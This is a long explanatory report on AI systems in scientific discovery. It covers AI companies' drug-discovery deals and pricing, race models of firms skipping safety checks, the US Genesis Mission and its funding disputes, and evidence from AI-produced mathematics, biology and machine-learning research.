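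OpenAI and Anthropic have both bought biotechnology start-ups. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic paid roughly $400 million for Coefficient Bio in April. OpenAI announced its purchase of Orchestra Bio in October. Orchestra's agents monitor studies, track drug project timelines and identify likely delays, which is closer to project management than to discovery. Mills explains the purchases partly by the need to grow beyond coding and cybersecurity, since investors want to know how far these companies can expand. She adds that AI companies want to be able to say they cured cancer.

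OpenAI's claims vary with the audience. In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company describes its life-sciences models as tools for synthesising evidence, generating hypotheses and supporting analysis, not as replacements for expert judgment or real-world tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further at a private preview of another model, Astra, in August, telling important customers that it could be the first model that "invents new things in a way that matters", according to a journalist's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Joins Salesforce, Others In Testing Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. A buyer should plan around the more modest description, because it leaves the testing to the buyer. A seller that charges by usage earns the same whether a hypothesis is right or wrong, while the drug company pays for the failed experiment.

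### How AI companies want to be paid for discoveries

OpenAI already sold subscriptions and charged business customers by usage, but in January 2026 Friar suggested that its income might come to depend on results. As AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy, she wrote, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". She did not define these terms, but an agreement based on intellectual property (IP), such as patents, might give OpenAI a royalty on a drug, while under outcome-based pricing the customer would pay only if the system got a result.

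Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of whatever its users discovered. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. He said the company was not making such deals at the time, and that any future one would be a separate agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. In February, Altman said OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs and take a royalty on its discoveries, though it had no such partnerships yet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

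In a hypothetical deal, OpenAI gives a drug company $5 million of computing for one drug candidate in return for 2% of sales. If the drug sells $500 million a year for ten years, the royalty comes to $100 million. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected royalty is $10 million, twice the outlay. But nine such deals in ten would return nothing, and the first payment might be ten years away. A rich drug company would do better on average to pay for the computing itself and keep the royalty, while a start-up with no money might accept the deal.

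Albergotti thinks drug companies will refuse the offer, which he compares to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of his next book. The comparison is fair if an AI model is one replaceable tool among many. Altman answers that discovery with AI will need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor in some cases, and investors expect a share.

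The OpenAI contracts that journalists have reported since then are less ambitious. In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request. Pricing a discovery this way is much harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) points out that even with ordinary sales, the two sides may argue over whether the software, a marketing campaign or the season produced the result.

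Apart from the question of who owns the patent, OpenAI and a drug company would have to agree on how much a model's suggestion contributed to a drug. This would be difficult because many people work on a drug before anyone knows whether it works. Lilly's contracts with Insilico and Profluent avoid part of this difficulty because those companies supply particular drugs, whose progress both sides can follow.

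### Reaching the result first

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, announced in April 2026 that it would use OpenAI's models across its business, and promised strict human oversight. One aim was to analyse huge datasets that hold up its researchers for weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Novo Nordisk to accelerate drug discovery and delivery* (2026). The Miami Herald, in *Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI to speed drug discovery*, inferred a competitive motive because Novo's lead over Lilly had narrowed. Novo launched a pill version of Wegovy in January, Lilly won US approval for its own weight-loss pill in April, and analysts think the market could exceed $100 billion a year within a decade. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* links the deal to pressure on OpenAI from its rival Anthropic.

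Checking results takes time, which can put a firm behind in a race. In an illustrative game, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both check their results, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one skips the checks, its chance rises to 90%, but it expects to lose 20 through mistakes, so it gets 70 and its rival gets 10. If both skip the checks, their chances are even again, and each expects 50 minus 20, or 30.

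| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| Firm A skips | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B checks, A gets 70 by skipping and 50 by checking. If B skips, A gets 30 by skipping and 10 by checking. Skipping is worth 20 more to A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both checked.

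Skipping the checks raises a firm's expected prize by 40, from 50 to 90 if its rival is careful and from 10 to 50 if its rival is careless. If the expected loss from mistakes is above 40, the firm does better to run the checks, whatever its rival does. With a loss of 45, skipping them gives 45 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 10 against a careless one. This holds only if the firm bears the loss itself. If faulty batteries do 60 worth of damage and customers bear 40 of it, the firm counts only the remaining 20 and skips the checks.

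*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more general race, between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

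If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of n teams will choose

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1 and two teams, s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

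In this model, the winner takes the risk even though it would suffer from the disaster too. For a fully hostile team, a disaster is no worse than losing, so fear of disaster alone will not make it careful. Similarly, in the two-firm game, a penalty must outweigh what a better chance of winning is worth to the firm.

Most commercial races are less extreme, because the firm that comes second usually still earns something. Novo and Lilly, for example, can both sell weight-loss pills. If the winner of the two-firm game gets 60 and the loser 40, a firm that skips checking while its rival checks expects 58 minus 20, or 38, compared with 50 if it checks. If its rival skips checking, the firm expects 30 by skipping too and 42 by checking. Both firms therefore check, even though the expected loss from mistakes is still only 20.

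Reputation can also discourage skipping, since a firm that sells a bad product may lose later sales, but only if buyers find out and know whom to blame. Regulation can take away the choice. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Drug companies already have a regulator and cannot skip human trials, however quickly a computer found the drug. The cost of a failed trial also gives them a reason to check a candidate early.

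But a trial tests only the drug in it, so it would not reveal that a faulty analysis had led the company to abandon a better one. The battery maker has even more room to skip checks. A safety test may catch a cell that overheats, but if the new electrolyte wears out after three winters, the company could win the contract long before its customers notice.

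## What do governments want from them?

Governments want research systems to make discoveries that benefit the whole country, such as a way to make electricity cheaper or a treatment for a childhood cancer. They also want analysis to inform their own decisions, such as advice on how to word a safety rule or a forecast of what a foreign army will probably do next.

The United States runs its discovery effort as a single programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he says America is in a race for dominance in AI and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. He put the Department of Energy in charge. The department maintains the country's nuclear warheads and runs national laboratories with supercomputers and particle accelerators.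 The journalist Adrian Cho calls its Office of Science the country's largest funder of the physical sciences.

### What the order told the department to build

The main thing the department has to build is the American Science and Security Platform, a secure system that connects computing power, AI agents, software for prediction and simulation, large models for particular sciences, data, and experimental and manufacturing equipment that AI can direct.

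Suppose a university team wants to find the battery maker's cold-weather electrolyte. On a finished platform, the team could search measurements from decades of federally funded battery research and have an agent propose recipes. A supercomputer would simulate the most promising ones, and a robotic laboratory would mix and test the best of those. This is the usual cycle of proposing and scoring, but with equipment few universities could afford.

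The order set a deadline for each stage.

| Deadline | What the Department of Energy had to do |
|---|---|
| January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials |
| February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computing resources available |
| March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
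| July 2026 (240 days) | Review which laboratories have robots that AI could direct |
| August 2026 (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president on progress, then do so every year |

Data may be the government's greatest advantage. Trump's order describes the federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection, but much of the data is not ready for use. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, said that putting data on a website for download does not make it ready for AI. If one laboratory recorded temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, for example, a chemist would probably notice, but a model might learn nonsense. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets so far,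 and Gil said a huge amount of work remained.

The order requires strict vetting of users, cybersecurity, and tracking of where data came from, but it does not require anyone to repeat an experiment before the department reports a result as an advance. This omission is worrying because chemists disputed the claims to have made new materials at A-Lab, which operated at one of the department's own laboratories.

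### Twice the science in ten years

The order contains no numerical target, but in its press release at the launch the department promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, as McKenzie (2025) reported. That works out at about 7% growth a year. Gil has since applied the target to all American research and development, public and private. At an event that the trade publication MeriTalk helped to organise, he said the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that Genesis should double what that money achieves.

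The Office of Science spends about $8 billion a year, less than 1% of that, so most of the doubling would have to happen in research the department does not pay for, much of it inside companies.

It is also unclear how to tell whether the target has been met. The annual report must cover publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but agents that draft papers could double the number of publications without producing twice as much new knowledge.

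Gil also makes bolder predictions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he expects AI systems to carry out the whole scientific method, from hypothesis to analysis, and to speed up research a hundredfold. This is compatible with his more modest forecast, because making half of a project a hundred times faster only about doubles the speed of the whole.

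### 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals

The first Genesis money went mostly to the national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million of awards in December 2025. The department then held a competition open to universities, companies and the laboratories. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, its largest response ever. It chose 278 projects in July 2026 and had chosen 297 by October, so fewer than 6% of the proposals succeeded.

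Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few of the projects, 157 companies take part.

Most of the grants are small. The 297 projects total $434 million and most last only nine months, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which summarises a Science News report. Twelve three-year projects chosen in October share $159 million, and one nuclear energy project gets $60 million. If the total includes both amounts, the other 284 projects get about $750,000 each on average. Nine months and $750,000 might be enough to show that a new way of working is feasible, but probably not that it leads to better discoveries.

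Several of the October projects suit the cycle of proposing and scoring. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is developing a system to design and run particle accelerators, which may have up to a million settings. Another team wants an agent to add hundreds of hours of running time a year to an accelerator in Michigan. Both have a fairly clear evaluator, because operators can measure the beam and count the hours. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a detailed simulation of its demonstration fusion device. The company can easily test settings in the simulation, but the results will be only as accurate as the physics in it.

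The University of California San Diego's task is to make a database of RNA structures five times larger. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, and the larger database should give RNA models more known structures to learn from.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for the technology in all these projects, which the department had called AI in July. Nothing in the project descriptions requires a system more intelligent than people, so readers can ignore the new name.

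The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies. These include datasets and the use of facilities as well as research awards, so the $5 billion may not all be cash. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later. If the $5 billion includes those sums, the military accounts for about 30% of it.

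Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Google's share in July was $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. These gifts are useful, but a company can value them at the price it charges customers, which may be well above the cost of providing them. They also introduce many scientists to the company's products. At the MeriTalk event, a Google representative offered the laboratories help with AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve.

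### The argument over money

An executive order cannot create a budget; only Congress can. In April 2026 Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The money would come from unspent funds in an earlier infrastructure law. He also asked for a 13% cut to the Office of Science. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

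| | 2026 budget | Trump's request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science, total | $8,250 million | $7,139 million | $8,525 million |
| Its biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |
| Its computing research | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | $1,175 million |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | – | $1,200 million | Nothing |

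The House Appropriations Committee listed Genesis among the work that its larger science budget would support. But it asked for more detail on what the programme would cost and what infrastructure it needed, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists. In November a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, less than 40% of what Trump had requested for the new office alone.

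Congress had until 11 December 2026 to pass a budget or extend the temporary law keeping spending at 2026 levels. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*, and the main dispute was over the war in Iran, not science. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another temporary law appeared inevitable. The White House suggested one lasting until 31 March. Congress still had no agreement on 3 December, when The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that the Democrats would take control of both chambers a month later.

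Another temporary law on the same terms would leave the new office without its $1.2 billion, but it would spare the research that Trump wanted to cut. Gil hopes Congress will eventually write Genesis into law with support from both parties, and he now needs the Democrats for that.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Many scientists suspect that Genesis is funded with money taken from the rest of the science budget. The worry began before the launch. When the department announced the new AI office in November 2025, Cho reported fears that the office would be carved out of the Office of Science.

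The evidence on where the money for the first awards came from mostly supports the critics. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, traces most of it to the department's regular budget and to funds that laboratories spend on research of their own choosing. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing on his personal website, likewise says that Genesis began by redirecting resources, without extra funding. A 2025 law did add $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all of that went into the awards, it would cover only about a third of the roughly $750 million in the December round and the 297 projects.

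But the Institute for Progress notes that some of the money moved under the Genesis name pays for work that the Office of Science was already funding, so the people who had it before don't necessarily lose it. For example, a materials group that already used machine learning could win a Genesis grant and carry on much as before, neither losing nor gaining from the change.

The 2027 request is stronger evidence for the complaint. The department explained its cuts to biological and environmental research by saying that its plan "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". According to AIP, the request would also close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility and end most of the department's management of earth and environmental data. This looks short-sighted even if AI is the priority, because the department wants AI to improve its models of the earth,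 and those models need new measurements for training and for checking their predictions.

Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). He also said Congress had to appropriate more money for research and development (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). More money would remove the conflict over funding, but his position is hard to reconcile with his own administration's request to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion.

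Few of the critics want Genesis to end. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that it should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists, engineers and mathematicians, asked for $600 million more for national missions including Genesis and $400 million more for basic research. Its top recommendation was more money for core science research, which it argued would advance new technologies and train more scientists and engineers.

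### What a government wants that a company does not

A company that comes second in a race can often still sell something, but a government that fears a rival's weapons may not think second place is worth much. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is high enmity, the condition under which each side cuts its precautions most. Gil has named China as the competitor and said that time is the one luxury the United States does not have. Among other governments, Britain has an AI for Science Strategy, the European Union has an initiative called RAISE, and China has a policy called "AI Plus".

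Rivalry also affects whether governments publish discoveries. If a Genesis team publishes the recipe for a better electrolyte, Chinese battery makers can read it. A government that cares more about winning than about spreading knowledge would keep the recipe secret. Trump's order calls for both international collaboration and compliance with export controls, and it leaves officials to decide which applies to a given result.

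Governments also want these systems for security, where they may need results that nobody will ever sell. The weapons laboratories take part in Genesis alongside the civilian ones. They can share a platform because a model that predicts how a material behaves under extreme heat, for example, could be useful for both a warhead and a fusion reactor.

The best economic reason for public money is that many discoveries benefit people who never pay the discoverer. Suppose a study of how electrolytes freeze would cost the battery maker $10 million, earn it $6 million, and save other companies and drivers $20 million. The battery maker would lose $4 million, so it won't do the study, even though the country as a whole would gain $16 million. The RNA database is probably a similar case, since any drug or seed company could use it once it exists.

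A government can also get companies to pool their data. A public platform could train one model on the battery maker's cold-weather records and a competitor's hot-weather records without showing either company the other's data. But each company would have to trust the platform's security, and its competitor might still benefit more from the model.

Finally, the government wants more people who can do this work. The department plans to start a fellowship for 100 doctoral students in 2027, with $20 million in initial funding. The students will train in both AI and their own scientific field, and the department hopes to shorten the doctorate from six or seven years to four.

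### Analysis for the state's own decisions

Government offices often automate mainly because they are short of staff. Suppose a British ministry asks the public to comment on proposed rules for school meals and gets 20,000 written replies. If an official can read and sort 40 an hour, the job takes 500 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's time. The British government has a tool called Consult that sorts such replies.

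Officials can test such a tool by sorting a sample of replies themselves and comparing the results. Suppose they find 100 replies that complain about cost. The tool marks 90, and 81 of those are among the officials' 100. The tool is correct for 90% of the replies it marks, and it finds 81% of the complaints. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how often two officials would agree, since some replies are vague.

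It also depends on which 19 complaints the tool missed. If most came from parents who write English as a second language, ministers would hear less from those parents, and the overall score would not show it. Because a consultation isn't a vote, one reply could also matter more than 5,000 copies of a campaign letter. For example, a school cook may point out that the new menu needs ovens that half the schools do not have, but a tool that counts themes might file that reply under "other".

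Drafting rules gives an automated analyst more influence. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to draft regulations. A language model can write a rule quickly, but American agencies generally also have to publish the proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain their reasons. A court can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. If a model writes that a new brake standard would prevent 300 deaths a year, someone has to find out where that figure came from. An understaffed agency will be tempted to skip that step, and any mistake may go unnoticed until a company sues.

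Intelligence agencies have far more intercepted messages, satellite pictures and foreign news than their staff can go through. Some of the people who produce this material are trying to mislead whoever reads it. If ten newspapers repeat one planted story, an automated analyst that counts them as ten sources will be very confident in a false conclusion. The analyst needs to trace each report to its origin, which is hard when the origin is secret.

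These agencies also have trouble finding an evaluator. Suppose a system warns that a neighbouring country will invade in the spring, the government moves troops to the border, and no invasion comes. The warning may have been false, or the troops may have deterred the invasion, and the agency may never learn which.

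## How good are these systems at research today?

How well a research system seems to do depends partly on how its work is checked. In mathematics, a program can check a proof line by line. In biology, someone has to run an experiment, and in machine-learning research, another researcher usually judges the work. Mathematics therefore offers the firmest evidence, and the systems have also done best there.

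### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to subfields, while others stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. An announcement that AI had solved "an Erdős problem" could therefore refer to a major result or a minor one. AI companies also disclosed little about how they got their results.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a test to fix this. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes 68 problems chosen by Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems. He picked them for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before.

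Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks that it has proved exactly the statement it received. People choose and state the problems, but nobody helps during an attempt.

Epoch AI tested five models this way. Two of OpenAI's older models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, but these attempts do not count towards its score.

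| | Problems solved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt per problem, $300 limit | 2 of 68 | About $20,000 |
| Astra, all attempts together | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 |
| Anyone, by any method, up to 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 | Unknown |

Epoch AI spent about $44,000 for each of the five solutions, including the cost of failed attempts. The successful attempts alone cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so a company that saw only those would underestimate the cost per solution by a factor of at least 30.

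Epoch AI's test is harder than ordinary mathematics because proofs must be written in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model taking the test could therefore find a proof but run out of budget before finishing the Lean version. The 3% is probably too low as an estimate of how often Astra can find an argument, but fair as an estimate of how often it can produce, for $300, a proof that needs no human referee.

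The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the 17 solutions to a single OpenAI release in October. The total rose quickly, from five to 17 in two months, but it includes solutions found by anyone, on any budget, with or without AI, so it doesn't show that a model would now score 25% on the original terms.

### The Riemann Hypothesis, in 17 million lines

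On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by at most roughly the square root of x. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10<sup>16</sup>, and the estimate would be off by at most something on the order of 100 million.

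Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only a short note and 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
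- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check is easy to overlook. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, a system could produce a valid but worthless disproof by pointing to the number 2.

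This is about as certain as new mathematics gets, but it is not evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge is a specialist who had worked with Claude for months. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work produced over 250,000 pages, and he admitted he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics before publishing. AI also may not be the only route to a proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still going through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

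Few people doubted the hypothesis, so confirming it adds little by itself. Mathematicians wanted a proof because they expected it to contain new ideas they could use elsewhere, and nobody can yet tell whether this one does.

In a similar case, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page English version, which OpenAI had not released. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and it covers only half of the official problem. The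 physicist Edward Witten guesses that the other half is "pretty far off".

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had received roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, so about 9% led to a result that OpenAI published. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) contrasts this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claims that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%.

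People seem to have played a small part in most cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. The average result used the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Some of the most important results are exceptions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that one about the zeta function did not follow the standard procedure, and that people edited the paper to make it readable. OpenAI also chose which results were significant enough to publish.

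About 156 of the 372, or 42%, came with a complete Lean proof. The steps in these proofs are almost certainly valid, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mismatches do occur. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with Lean code attached. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the code does not correspond to the written paper, so the Lean check did not verify the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

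The zeta result is better supported than most, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, and a second person has repeated the check. The model proved that the zeta function and a family of similar functions are never zero when the real part of the input exceeds 7/8. This implies that the estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>, which is 100 trillion when x is 10<sup>16</sup>. The limit is very loose, but nobody had proved one of its kind before. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made part of the result redundant by lowering 7/8 to 1/2 for the zeta function, but it doesn't cover the similar functions.

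The other 216 or so families had no complete Lean proof, so people have to read and check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. In Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, says he expects people to find more mistakes.

A result can be much less certain than it looks when its proof relies on other unconfirmed papers. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions, a question related to one that David Hilbert asked in 1900. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which were also unconfirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be about 73%.

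Mathematicians have complained about the writing even more than about the errors. The release includes a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the text unclear and full of references to earlier work with no explanation of why it applied. Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague, as a journal editor, would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin".

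OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The group has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, mathematicians were still criticising AI companies for papers that hardly anyone can follow. It seems reasonable to treat the results with Lean proofs as probably correct, once someone has checked that the Lean statements match those in the papers, and the rest as serious claims that still need refereeing.

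### Biology: people still run the experiments

Ghareeb and colleagues (2026), at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, built Robin, which combines agents that read papers with agents that analyse data. They used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. It proposed drugs that might do this and a way to measure their effect. People ran the experiments on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the measurements and proposed the next drugs to test.

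The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats. FutureHouse said the project took about two and a half months, from the first idea to a submitted paper.

The laboratory compared treated cells with untreated ones, which is a sound way to test whether ripasudil affects those cells but not to measure how much Robin contributed. For that, specialists would have to draw up their own list of drugs, and the laboratory would have to test the drugs on both lists without knowing which list each came from. Emami and colleagues also class Robin among the systems that let scientists comment between stages, so scientists may have supplied some of the judgment. The leukaemia tests of Co-Scientist's proposals have the same weakness.

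In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in 2025, a language model played a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic. These agents held meetings about how to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would stick to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They chose the design programs and wrote the code that connected them. A human researcher set the agendas and wrote about 1% of the words.

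The agents started from four known nanobodies and designed 92 altered versions, which human scientists then made and tested. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form. Two bound better to a recent variant than the nanobodies they came from, while still binding to the original virus. Two in 92 is a low yield, but it may be enough if a laboratory can test all 92 together. Binding to a virus protein in a laboratory test is far from showing that a nanobody can protect a patient.

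### Machine learning: the judges are other researchers

In machine learning, an agent can run its own experiments because they consist of code. Judging whether the finished study was worth doing is harder, and only researchers can do it.

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is the best-known attempt to have AI produce whole research papers. In 2025, its developers chose three of its papers and, with the organisers' permission, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The published account of the system followed in 2026.

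The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepts closer to 30%. If three average papers each have a 70% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 97%, and on average about two would. The program had one paper accepted out of three, after people had picked the most promising ones. This is evidence that it can sometimes write a passable workshop paper, but not that it can pass peer review as most scientists use the phrase.

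Reviewers can also miss borrowed ideas. Emami and colleagues cite an expert review that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers written by language models and AI scientist systems.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used stricter judges. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

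Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. But they know the problem better than a workshop reviewer with many papers to read, so their verdict is probably more useful to a company deciding whether to act on such a result.

### Cheap failures and expensive judgment

Astra's repeated attempts illustrate much of the difference between these cases. It proved one Erdős problem in one of three attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance, three attempts will produce at least one proof about 70% of the time, and ten attempts about 98% of the time. Lean automatically rejects failed proofs, so a failed attempt costs only the money spent running it.

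Without Lean, the same ten attempts would give a mathematician about three correct proofs and seven plausible wrong ones, with nothing to show which were correct. If each took a week to read, the mathematician might be better off working on the problem directly. A research system with a low success rate can thus be very useful if its results are easy to check, but nearly useless otherwise.

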